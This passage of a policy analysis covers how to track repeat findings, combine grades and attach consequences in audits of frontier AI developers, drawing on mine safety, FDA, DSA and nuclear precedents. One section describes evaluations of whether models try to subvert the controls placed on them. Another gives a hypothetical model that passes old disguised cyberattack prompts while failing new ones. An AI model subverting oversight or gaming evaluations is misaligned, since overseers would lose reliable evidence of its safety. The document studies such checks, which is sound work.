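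Nobody seems to have published how often the same observation returns at the same FDA-inspected plant. The available counts group observations by subject. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Lessons from FDA 483s and cGMP Inspection Data* (2019) covers 3,424 inspection forms from 2014 to 2018, with an average of 3,362 observations a year. Laboratory controls were the most common subject, with 2,603 observations, but that total doesn't separate repeat observations at the same plant from observations at different plants.

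Repeat findings affect enforcement. BioPharm International's *New Year, Same Challenges* (2025) lists a series of repeat violations among the reasons for a warning letter. Outsourced Pharma (2024) counted 94 drug warning letters that followed on-site inspections in fiscal 2023, up from 74 the year before, but there seems to be no published count of how many such letters cite repeats. A yearly AI audit could avoid this gap with little extra work if it gave each finding a permanent number and recorded that number on any repeat.

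### The Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. US law had given the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) a strong power over repeat offenders since 1977. Once MSHA notifies a mine's operator of a pattern of "significant and substantial" violations, it can order miners out of the affected area each time it finds another such violation, until the operator fixes the problem.

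MSHA had never successfully used that power, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010). The agency took almost 13 years to write the regulations, and it added two limits that the law didn't require. It would count only final citations, meaning those no longer open to challenge, and it would warn a mine of a "potential" pattern before declaring an actual one. For nearly 17 years after that, its district offices screened mines by their own methods and never put one on pattern status.

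In 2007 MSHA switched to a computer program that compared each mine with ten criteria. Over five rounds of screening, the numbers shrank at every stage:

| Stage, 2007–2009 | Mines |
|---|---|
| Program identified a potential pattern | 89 |
| MSHA sent a warning letter | 68 |
| District manager recommended a pattern notice | 9 |
| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

Ten coal mines met the criteria but got no letter because managers had capped the number of mines per office or district to limit the work of monitoring them. Of the nine mines that district managers recommended for a notice, three avoided one after the department's lawyers, expecting a legal challenge, reviewed the citations and staff removed the "significant and substantial" label from some of them. MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but did not enforce it after the review commission modified some of the citations it was based on.

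Upper Big Branch was missing from the last list before the explosion because of a programming error. Joe Main, the head of MSHA, told Insurance Journal (2010) that the error had no effect on the disaster, because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65% even without a warning. Main had an interest in saying so, and his figure does little to justify the rule. A mine that received a warning could avoid pattern status by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30%, or to the national average, during a single inspection period. Without the error, MSHA would probably have sent Upper Big Branch a warning letter and then not placed it in pattern status.

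This test measured a short-term drop in citations, not whether the operator had removed the cause. Of the warned mines that MSHA monitored, 94% passed. When the Office of Inspector General extended the calculation, 89% still met the standard after two inspection periods and 85% after three. In a rough comparison group of eight of the coal mines that had avoided a letter because of the caps, only three met the standard after one period. The warnings may well have helped, but the comparison group is tiny and not random.

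The Office of Inspector General also reran the screening on one day's data with different definitions. Once the programming errors were corrected, 21 mines met the standard criteria. Shortening the look-back from 24 months to 12 gave 29 mines, only nine of which were on the first list. Counting citations as soon as inspectors issued them gave 91. Only the definitions differed between these calculations, so their effect is at least as large in real records as in the invented audit above.

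The Office of Inspector General recommended that MSHA reconsider both of the limits it had set for itself. In a rule that took effect in March 2013, MSHA dropped the warning stage and allowed itself to count citations that operators were still contesting. A citation that a judge later throws out may now count against an operator, but operators can no longer keep their records clean just by filing appeals. For AI audits, a sensible rule would count a finding from the day the auditor records it and remove it if an appeal succeeds.

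### Closer inspection and concealment

A high repeat rate could also arise because auditors who know where last year's problem was will look there again. Suppose 5% of records are faulty in every area of a company. An auditor who checks 60 records in the area of last year's finding has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, but a 40% chance in an area where they check ten. The old problem will look persistent and the new area clean, although both areas have the same fault rate.

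Some evidence suggests that returning inspectors miss problems. In the restaurant and factory studies described earlier, inspectors who had visited before recorded fewer violations. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports a study of medical-device makers in which the hazard of a recall, meaning its likelihood over time, was 21% higher after a second inspection by the same investigator and 57% higher after a third. But none of these studies separates old problems from new ones, so a returning inspector could be good at finding old problems and bad at finding new ones. Auditors can address this by drawing two samples, one aimed at last year's findings and one chosen at random, and reporting repeats from each separately.

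Punishing repeats also gives companies a reason to keep the first finding from being recorded. When MSHA wrote its 1990 regulations, commenters warned that counting only final citations would lead mine operators to contest every serious one. A company that expects a heavy penalty may stop writing down its own recurring problems, which would make its repeat rate look better as its safety got worse. Auditors should therefore say who discovered each repeat. If a developer finds a repeat, reports it and starts a proper repair before the audit, it has shown that part of its process works.

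A change of auditor can make repeat findings harder to trace. X's first auditor under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report, and X then hired another firm. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that only two of the 19 services with two rounds of reports changed auditors. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that X received no negative opinion on any single obligation in the second round, though its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open European Commission investigations. X may have fixed its problems, or the new auditor may have judged them differently. A new auditor should have to list every finding from the previous report and state what happened to it, to help readers tell which.

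### Pornhub's second non-compliant rating

Pornhub kept FTI Consulting as its auditor, and in 2026 FTI rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across the site. It argued that checks would push people toward less safe sites and put adult users' privacy at risk, but FTI rejected that reasoning.

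The criterion became more specific between the two audits. The DSA requires "appropriate and proportionate measures" to protect minors, which leaves much open to interpretation. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines under which a user's own statement of age is no longer enough. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that the guidelines are not binding but were likely to shape the 2025–2026 audits. It is still fair to call the finding a repeat, because FTI had already rated Pornhub non-compliant in the first year, and the company's decision not to verify ages throughout the site was the same both times. If FTI had accepted the site's measures in the first year and rejected them in the second, this would be a new finding under a stricter reading.

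Pornhub's repeat finding differs from the unsigned memo because no earlier fix lapsed. In OSHA's terms, it is closer to a failure to abate. Pornhub disagrees with the requirement as the auditor applies it. A third audit with the same result would add little, so the disagreement has to go to someone who can settle it.

The Commission had opened its own investigation of Pornhub and three other sites in May 2025. It reached a preliminary finding against all four on 26 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Four pornographic content platforms subject to formal investigation by European Commission*. Minors could enter the sites with a single click, and the Commission did not consider self-declaration of age sufficient, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. By late November the sites had offered commitments that the Commission judged inadequate, and they were still negotiating, according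 to Urfi (2026), in *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat*, citing the Financial Times. Urfi adds that both sides worry that strict rules could drive users to smaller, less supervised sites, so Pornhub's argument isn't frivolous even if its auditor was right to reject it.

Industry totals would not have shown this repeat. KPMG found the same share of negative opinions on protecting minors in the 2024 and 2025 reports. Pornhub first came under the audit duty in the second round, so a steady percentage does not mean the same platforms kept failing.

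### When the model has changed

Frontier developers will often be able to say that the model in last year's finding is no longer in use. The Illinois Act gives them a reason to say so, because it sets higher fines for repeat violations. Disputes over what counts as a repeat could begin in Illinois in 2029, with the second round of audits.

An auditor could treat a failure in a new model as the same finding if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

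1. Would the new failure also have broken the requirements in force at the earlier audit?
2. Had the deadline for the earlier repair passed when the new failure happened?
3. Would removing the earlier cause have prevented the new failure?

If only the second answer is no, the original finding is still open, and the auditor should add the new failure to it. If the third answer is no, the failure is a new finding, and the auditor might note that it resembles an old one.

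Suppose the developer skipped the cyberattack test in March 2028. The auditor records the cause as an access system that doesn't check for test results before letting engineers use a model. The developer promises a repair by June and adds the cyberattack test to its launch checklist. In February 2029, a different team gives engineers a new model with a new design before anyone has run the biological-weapons test.

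The finding is a repeat, despite the developer's objection that the model, the team and the test are all different. The developer's framework already required both tests in 2028, the June deadline had passed, and an access system that blocked any model without its required results would have stopped both handovers. The finding would be new if the team had run the biological-weapons test on time but on an outdated copy of the model, because blocking access until a result existed would not have prevented that mistake.

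The third question has to refer to the cause the auditor recorded, not the repair the company chose. Otherwise a company could promise a very narrow repair, such as adding one line to a checklist, and almost nothing would count as a repeat. It would help if the auditor wrote down at the first audit what would count as a recurrence. Here that could be "any model reaches engineers without a result for every required test".

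Causes are harder to establish when the finding is about how a model behaves, since even its developer may not know why it fails. The auditor can use new test questions to check whether the weakness remains. Suppose the framework allows a model to comply with at most 2% of disguised requests for help with a cyberattack, and the old model complied with 30 out of 200. The new model complies with only two of the same 200 requests, but with 28 of 200 new ones that use the same disguise. The developer has evidently fixed the model's responses to the old requests without fixing the weakness, so the finding is a repeat. If the new model complied with only three of the new requests, there would be no finding, because it would be within the limit. If it resisted the old disguise but exceeded the limit on an unrelated one, the finding would be new.

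To make this comparison, the auditor has to keep the first year's requests, the model's raw answers and the scoring program. The auditor also has to write new requests that the developer has not seen.

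## Combining findings into one published result

An audit may produce dozens of graded findings, but most readers want to know whether the developer passed. The rule for combining these findings into an overall verdict can matter more than any single grade. According to KPMG, auditors working under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2025 gave a negative opinion on only 6% of the obligations they judged, yet 19 of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion.

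### Four rules applied to the same findings

Suppose an auditor checks the imaginary developer against 50 requirements and records nine findings on the three-grade scale suggested earlier. One gets the top grade because the company released a model without the cyberattack test and nobody can show that another safeguard was working. Two get the middle grade, for late incident reports and for contractors who kept their access after leaving. The other six get the lowest grade, for unsigned memos and similar lapses.

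| Rule | How it works here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worst finding decides | A top grade means fail, a middle grade means conditional pass | Fail |
| Weighted score | Start at 100 and deduct 10 for each top finding, 3 for each middle one and 1 for each lowest one; the pass mark is 75 | 78, pass |
| Count thresholds | Fail at two top findings or five middle ones; conditional pass at one top finding or two middle ones | Conditional pass |
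| No overall verdict | Publish the grades only | 1 top, 2 middle, 6 lowest |

The score lets the company make up for an untested model by keeping good records everywhere else. Another company with 26 paperwork lapses and nothing worse would score 74 and fail. Raising the deduction for a top finding from 10 to 20 would make the first company fail too. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between 10 and 20, because they would have to decide how many unsigned memos are as bad as one untested model.

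Count thresholds are easier to explain, but an auditor can change the result by splitting or merging findings. If this auditor recorded the missing test and the missing approval as two top findings, the company would fail.

Letting the worst finding decide the result avoids both problems, but the result then depends on one grade. If the auditor accepted a filter's logs as proof of a second safeguard, the finding about the skipped test would drop to the middle grade and the company would get a conditional pass.

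An auditor can also publish the grades without an overall verdict. Other people then tend to supply one. Three of the 2025 DSA reports stated no overall opinion, and KPMG inferred one from the opinions on individual obligations.

### Results of the Digital Services Act audits

The DSA requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. For each obligation, the auditor gives one of three opinions. "Positive" means the service complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but the auditor recommends improvements, and "negative" means it did not comply. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer and explains why. The auditor also gives an opinion on the service as a whole.

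KPMG, which performs some of these audits itself, compared the first two rounds:

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| **Single obligations** | | |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| **Overall opinion** | | |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No opinion | 2 | 2 |

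According to Compact, every 2024 report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. So 18 reports had at least one failure, but only 16 had a negative overall opinion. The other two presumably had no overall opinion.

In these results, one negative opinion seems enough to make the whole report negative. X is an exception because its overall opinion in 2025 was negative even though it received no negative opinion on any obligation.

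The 2026 reports will be hard to compare with these. Compact expected the third round to cover new rules on researchers' access to data and a code of conduct on disinformation, and more obligations give services more chances to fail. One 2026 result, the second non-compliant rating for Pornhub described earlier, is already known. KPMG published its count of the 2025 reports in January 2026, so a similar count of the 2026 reports may appear early in 2027.

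### How a 6% failure rate fails almost everyone

Suppose a service has 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one. The chance that it avoids any failure is:

(1 − 0.06)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

About 5% of services, or one service out of 23, would have a clean record, compared with 0.3% at the 2024 failure rate of 11%. The overall opinions hardly changed because nearly halving the failure rate reduces the expected share of services with at least one failure only from 99.7% to 95.5%.

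Real obligations vary in difficulty and are not independent. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to contest it, and negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43% in KPMG's count. Negative opinions on recommender systems fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. If some obligations are much harder than others but the average failure rate stays the same, fewer services will have a clean record than the formula predicts. More services will have a clean record than it predicts if failures cluster in a few badly run ones.

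The percentages also depend on how auditors divide up their conclusions. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in 2024 but the highest share of them of any service in 2025. Its 2025 auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation in the article, so a single negative opinion could count several times.

The Illinois Act already gives developers an incentive to promise less, and a rule that a single failure is enough to fail the company would also strengthen that incentive. If each promise has a 6% chance of failing, a developer whose framework contains ten checkable promises has a 54% chance of a clean record, compared with 5% for a developer that makes 50.

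The problem comes more from the lack of severity grades than from the worst-finding rule. A late email about a deleted post and a failure to protect children each count as one negative opinion. The FDA also classifies an inspection by its worst area, but its worst class is rare because minor problems don't qualify for it. If AI developers failed only for a top-grade finding, and each of 50 requirements had a 0.5% chance of producing one, 78% of developers would not fail.

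### The Eticas method

Galdon Clavell and colleagues at the audit firm Eticas also grade each type of risk by its worst result, and add a flag for how far the problem extends. In their example of a model that revealed email addresses, the most severe of the three check results sets the grade at E, the worst possible. The flag is "systemic" because two of the results had a severity of at least 3 out of 5.

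The average disclosure rate across those checks was 45%. The model never revealed an address when the request contained no example of such a disclosure, but did so about half the time after a single example. This difference is the most useful result, and the average hides it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues keep different types of personal data separate for the same reason, since a combined result would make a model that protects phone numbers but leaks addresses look mediocre at protecting both.

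To grade a whole category, such as privacy, they again start with the worst grade and adjust it for how many types of risk cause concern. The example covers only one type of risk, so it doesn't show how well this works. They also keep most of their severity thresholds private, so outsiders could not recompute most of the grades.

The flag would suit audits of company conduct. If the imaginary developer had to run eight tests before release, the auditor could record "top, isolated" if it skipped one and "top, systemic" if it skipped five. Both are failures, but skipping five tests is a much bigger problem. Eticas's practice of listing what it has not tested is also worth copying. Its entry for leaks of personal data includes leaks from one customer to another, with an empty space where the tests would go.

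### Obligations that DSA auditors did not judge

The worst finding can only decide the result if the auditor has looked for it. In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, according to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. The Commission was investigating both platforms, and EY said the Commission might have significant contrary evidence that EY had not seen. The gaps included the law's central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights, public health and civic debate.

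Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA. The law lets a platform redact sensitive information from the public report, but the auditor must still do the work. FTI Consulting judged X on obligations under investigation and found failures, so such judgments are evidently possible. DSA Observatory traces the practice to guidance from an industry coalition that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte and suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

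Even when auditors judged the systemic-risk duties, they mostly checked procedures. One of these duties is to assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. DSA Observatory found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether any particular launch had needed an assessment. X was the only service to receive a negative opinion on these duties in that round.

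Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Where the law was vague, EY cited Facebook's own definitions, including one that treats 72 hours as "timely" for handling a complaint. An AI auditor who accepted a developer's definition of "promptly" in the same way would be checking the developer against a standard the developer had set.

In the auditors' defense, KPMG describes the systemic-risk articles as broad and open to subjective interpretation, and sees a need for further guidance. Holznagel concedes that the detailed EU rules for auditors are ambiguous in places. But unclear law is a reason to give a cautious opinion rather than a positive one. Auditors were somewhat more critical in the second round. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, 30% of opinions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative, while 17% of services got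 no conclusion.

Disclaimers can also make the totals look better. KPMG's three percentages for individual obligations add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. X's new auditor withheld judgment on some duties that FTI had rated negative. That would lower the share of negative opinions even if X had changed nothing.

Auditors also treated the same uncertainty in opposite ways. Open investigations led to a negative overall opinion for X, but to no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram. An investigation isn't proof of a failure, so it should not produce a negative result by itself. For AI audits, the following order would be more consistent:

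1. If the auditor has established a top-grade failure that is still open, the company fails, whatever else the auditor could not examine.
2. Otherwise, if the auditor could not examine a requirement that protects against catastrophic harm, the result is no opinion.
3. Otherwise, an open middle-grade finding leads to a conditional pass, and anything less to a pass.

If the second rule came first, a developer that expected to fail could get "no opinion" by withholding some unrelated records.

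### ChatGPT's first audit

The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA in August 2026. The extra duties for the largest services apply four months after the Commission notifies the company, so they start in December 2026. The first audit is due within a year, around December 2027. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish the report, so it may not be public until about March 2028.

The auditor's approach to algorithms will matter more for ChatGPT than it did for social media. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give an opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", as Holznagel quotes it. That disclaimer still left much of YouTube to audit, including its terms of service and complaint forms. ChatGPT is mostly an algorithmic system, so the same disclaimer would exclude most of the product.

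The audit will also check compliance with the DSA, not with OpenAI's own safety framework, so a positive opinion would be little evidence that the company had tested its models for dangerous capabilities on time.

### The scope dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI

OpenAI is already in a dispute over how much an outside assessor may examine. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

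OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Faisal (2026) quotes both men in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* and reports that the talks are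 continuing.

The disagreement may be mainly about Chen's word "initial". The November announcement also described access for a "first stage", so OpenAI could be planning to widen it later, whereas Meinke was describing the full scope as OpenAI had interpreted it. Without the contract, outsiders can't tell who is right. But if the scope stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo could assess at most part of the first claim, for one model. Records from training cannot show what models did during internal use. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, also considers the access insufficient for the claims Apollo is supposed to assess.

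A narrow scope is less of a problem if readers know about it from the start. OpenAI announced that the first phase of METR's alignment assessment would cover only one training run, the company's largest using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, what the group expects to publish, and the conditions its staff will work under. If either group reports no problems, readers can tell that the finding applies to only a small part of OpenAI.

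Assessors also have limited access to employees, who often know where the problems are. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

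Apollo did negotiate useful publication rights. In the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's two planned reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess, so even if its access stays narrow, readers won't mistake a lack of findings on those questions for approval.

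### What the auditor should publish

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. An audit could use a similar format, with one line for each requirement and the conclusion next to it. A summary would come first. For the invented audit, it might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | 50 requirements in the framework in force on 3 March; four model launches; no access to staff messages |
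| Assurance level | AAL-2, because the auditor saw samples of logs and decision records |
| Overall result | Fail, because a top-grade finding is open |
| Requirements | 38 met, 9 not met, 3 not assessed |
| Grades | 1 top (isolated), 2 middle, 6 lowest |
| Open findings | The skipped test and the late incident reports, each with its number, grade and repair deadline |
| Redactions | Technical details of the contractor finding, removed at the developer's request |
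| Expiry | 31 December, or earlier if one of the listed events happens |

The published result should give the number of unassessed requirements next to the number of failures. "Nine failures out of 50" is misleading if the auditor examined only 47. The auditor should also name the three unassessed requirements, since an unexamined rule on signatures matters much less than an unexamined test for biological weapons.

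Redactions should never change the counts. If the developer has a good reason to hide how a safeguard failed, the public version can leave out the explanation but keep the finding's number, grade and general subject. Otherwise readers couldn't tell that a finding had been redacted. The auditor should also state who asked for each redaction and whether it hides evidence that readers need to judge the conclusion.

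The list of open findings needs a date, because a developer may fix a problem between the last day of the audit and publication. It is fair to report the fix, but as a separate entry. If the auditor removed the finding instead, readers would not learn that the company had released an untested model.

### When the result should expire

DSA and Illinois audits are yearly, and a year is a long time for a frontier developer. A result based on four launches could still be on the company's website after two more. The year should also run from the last day the auditor collected evidence, not from publication. Otherwise, a report that took several months to write would stay valid for well over a year after that day.

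Some events should end the result sooner, or at least part of it:

- **A new model:** conclusions about how the earlier models behave do not extend to it, but conclusions about the company's incident reporting can stand.
- **A material change to the framework:** conclusions about the changed commitments lapse.
- **The loss of a safeguard that affected a grade:** if a finding got the middle grade because an independent filter was working, and the company switches the filter off, the auditor has to grade the finding again.
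- **A serious incident:** the auditor suspends the conclusions about the safeguards involved until someone has established what failed.
- **Evidence that somebody falsified records:** the auditor suspends the whole result.

The auditor should write this list before the audit starts, when neither side knows which event will happen. The contract should also require the developer to report these events within a few days. Otherwise, the auditor would probably not hear about a disabled filter until the next annual visit.

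## Setting the consequence for each grade

A severity grade shows how bad a lapse was, but nobody has to act on it unless a law or contract attaches a consequence. Auditors can do little more than record a finding, report it and recommend a repair. Others decide whether to stop the use of a model, withdraw a certificate or fine the developer. For frontier AI, most of those powers are very new or not yet in force.

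### Who can impose what

The table runs roughly from the mildest consequence to the most severe, as things stand in December 2026.

| Step | Who can impose it on a frontier developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the report | The auditor | Audit contract |
| Repair deadline | A certifier; other auditors can only recommend one | ISO/IEC 42001 certification contract |
| Report to the board | An auditor or assessor whose contract allows it | Contract; the voluntary White House accord |
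| Report to government | An auditor or assessor whose contract allows it; Illinois will require developers to send in audit reports from 2028 | Contract; SB 315 |
| Publication | An auditor or assessor whose contract allows it; Illinois from 2028 | Contract; SB 315 |
| Restriction on use | The developer; the European Commission, for models on the EU market | The developer's own framework; EU AI Act |
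| Suspension of a certificate | The certifier | Certification contract |
| Fine | California's attorney general; the European Commission; Illinois's attorney general from 2027 | SB 53; EU AI Act; SB 315 |

The biggest gap is in restrictions on use. The Illinois Act doesn't give any official the power to order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. The closest it comes is a rule that, from 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement, which covers matters such as its owners and contact details. The state agency can charge a developer that ignores this rule $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and the daily charge would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

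If an Illinois auditor discovered in 2028 that engineers were using a model without the promised cyberattack test, only the company's managers could make them stop. The auditor could prepare for this with a contract in which the developer agrees to pause use of a model after a top-grade finding and allows the auditor to publish any failure to do so.

### Fines under state law

The Illinois General Assembly listed five failures for which a large developer can face a fine:

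- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its framework;
- failing to have the independent audit done;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, by filing a civil suit.

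A bad audit result is not on the list of violations that carry penalties. The attorney general would have to prove the violation behind it, presumably using the audit report as a starting point. Auditors have to describe only "material" deviations from the framework, but the penalty clause on breaking the framework has no such limit. If the framework requires a signature on every release memo, one unsigned memo is technically a violation, though the state seems very unlikely to sue over it.

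"Subsequent" also seems broader than "repeat". The Act doesn't require the later violation to resemble the first one, and it sets no look-back period. A developer that paid a fine for a late document in 2028 could apparently face the $3 million limit for a skipped test in 2031. The Act also has no rule for counting violations. Six weeks of using an untested model might be one violation or 42. One violation seems the better reading, because the legislature wrote a daily penalty for the filing rule but not here.

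These fines are small for the companies involved. The law covers developers with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.006%. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level could cost more than the fine for refusing it. The lawsuit and the publicity would probably worry the company more than the fine.

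Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. The skipped test could therefore already lead to a fine in California. But California doesn't require an audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes, so its attorney general might never learn that the test didn't run.

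### Certificates and fines under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act provides for suspending and withdrawing the certificates that notified bodies issue for certain high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification or inside medical devices. Notified bodies are organizations that EU countries have authorized to assess these systems. The models that frontier developers train do not receive these certificates.

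Under Article 44, if a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict its certificate, taking proportionality into account, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal. This is a sensible mix of rule and judgment, because the body can't ignore the failure but can choose a response that fits it. The duties behind these certificates don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how often notified bodies will use this power.

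General-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act, which the European Commission enforces directly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the Illinois maximum. However, skipping a test promised in the company's framework breaches the Act only if the Act required that test, which is less clear for a model the company has used only in-house.

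A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could also lose the certificate. Certifiers' rules require them to suspend it if the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements. Suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the company hasn't fixed the problem by then, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The company can keep operating without the certificate, so the severity of the penalty depends on whether its customers care about certification.

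### What follows FDA's worst inspection class

FDA has many more options than any AI regulator. FDA's *Pharmaceutical Inspections and Compliance* describes what can happen after an inspection is classified as Official Action Indicated, the worst class. The agency can refuse to approve new drugs that the plant would make, send a warning letter telling the firm that it has broken federal law, hold a regulatory meeting with the firm's leaders, or ask for a recall. It can also put a foreign plant on import alert to help stop its products at the border. If the firm still doesn't fix the problem, the Department of Justice can go to court for an injunction that shuts the plant, a seizure of drugs, or a criminal conviction.

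FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* covers 1,309 inspections of drug plants in fiscal 2025, including 61 by foreign partner agencies. Of the 1,309 inspections, 18% ended in Official Action, compared with about 4% of all FDA inspections, most of which concern food. The 18% figure is inconsistent with the statement on FDA's compliance page that more than 90% of inspections found acceptable compliance, though that statement may date from an earlier year.

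FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts what the agency did in calendar 2025. The shares below are calculated from the two reports:

| Step | Number | Rough share of 1,309 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Official Action class | About 236 | 18% |
| Warning letter to a manufacturer after an inspection | About 110 | 8% |
| Import alert after an inspection | About 21 | 1.6% |

These shares are approximate because the periods differ by three months and a letter comes about half a year after its inspection. About 15 more warning letters and many of the 55 other import alerts came from requests for records. The rest of those alerts followed a plant's failure to answer a request or FDA's own testing of products. The office also held 85 regulatory meetings, but not all were with manufacturers or followed an inspection. The previous year looks similar. GMP Publishing's *FDA 2024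 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 105 warning letters for fiscal 2024, when FDA did 972 such inspections itself.

About half of the inspections in FDA's worst class, Official Action, lead to a warning letter. Import alerts apply only to foreign plants, which had about 80 of the Official Action results, so perhaps a quarter of those plants ended up on one. Court orders are much rarer. FDA's inspection report for fiscal 2024 treats going straight from a routine inspection to a seizure, injunction or prosecution as little more than a theoretical possibility.

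FDA refuses approvals much more often. It reviewed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from fiscal 2024 and 2025 that required a facility assessment, and found that problems at a plant had blocked 12% of them. In more than half of these cases, the plant already had an actual or potential Official Action class. One plant can hold up many applications, so the 12% measures blocked applications rather than sanctioned plants. Still, the consequence companies face most often is that a future product is blocked while their current ones stay on sale.

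All this takes a long time. The FDA report for fiscal 2024 gives median delays for plants named in pending drug applications:

| Action | From the list of observations to the action | From the action to its resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 183 days | 1,722 days (4.7 years) |
| Import alert | 159 days | 1,455 days (4.0 years) |
| Regulatory meeting | 168 days | 967 days (2.6 years) |

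The first column is based on only 27 actions and the second on 23. The first is also probably too low, because FDA left out actions that followed inspections from earlier years, so a delay of more than a year could not appear. The second covers only cases that FDA resolved in fiscal 2024, so it leaves out firms that never fix their plants, whose cases stay open.

A drug plant often makes the same product for decades, so a letter that arrives after six months still matters. If an auditor reported an AI developer's skipped test on 3 March and the consequence took 183 days, it would arrive on 2 September, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. AI auditors and regulators will need some consequences that take effect within days.

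### The nuclear action matrix

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides in advance how it will respond to the colored findings described earlier. Its action matrix has five columns, and a plant moves to the right as findings accumulate. The column names below are from the NRC's 2024 manual. The triggers are simplified, and "safety area" means what the NRC calls a cornerstone, such as emergency preparedness.

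| Column | Typical trigger | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Licensee Response | Everything green | Routine inspections; the operator fixes problems itself |
| Regulatory Response | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the weak area |
| Degraded Performance | One yellow result, or three white ones in the same safety area | A broader extra inspection |
| Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | One red result, several yellow ones, or a safety area that stays degraded | An inspection of safety across the plant; possibly an order |
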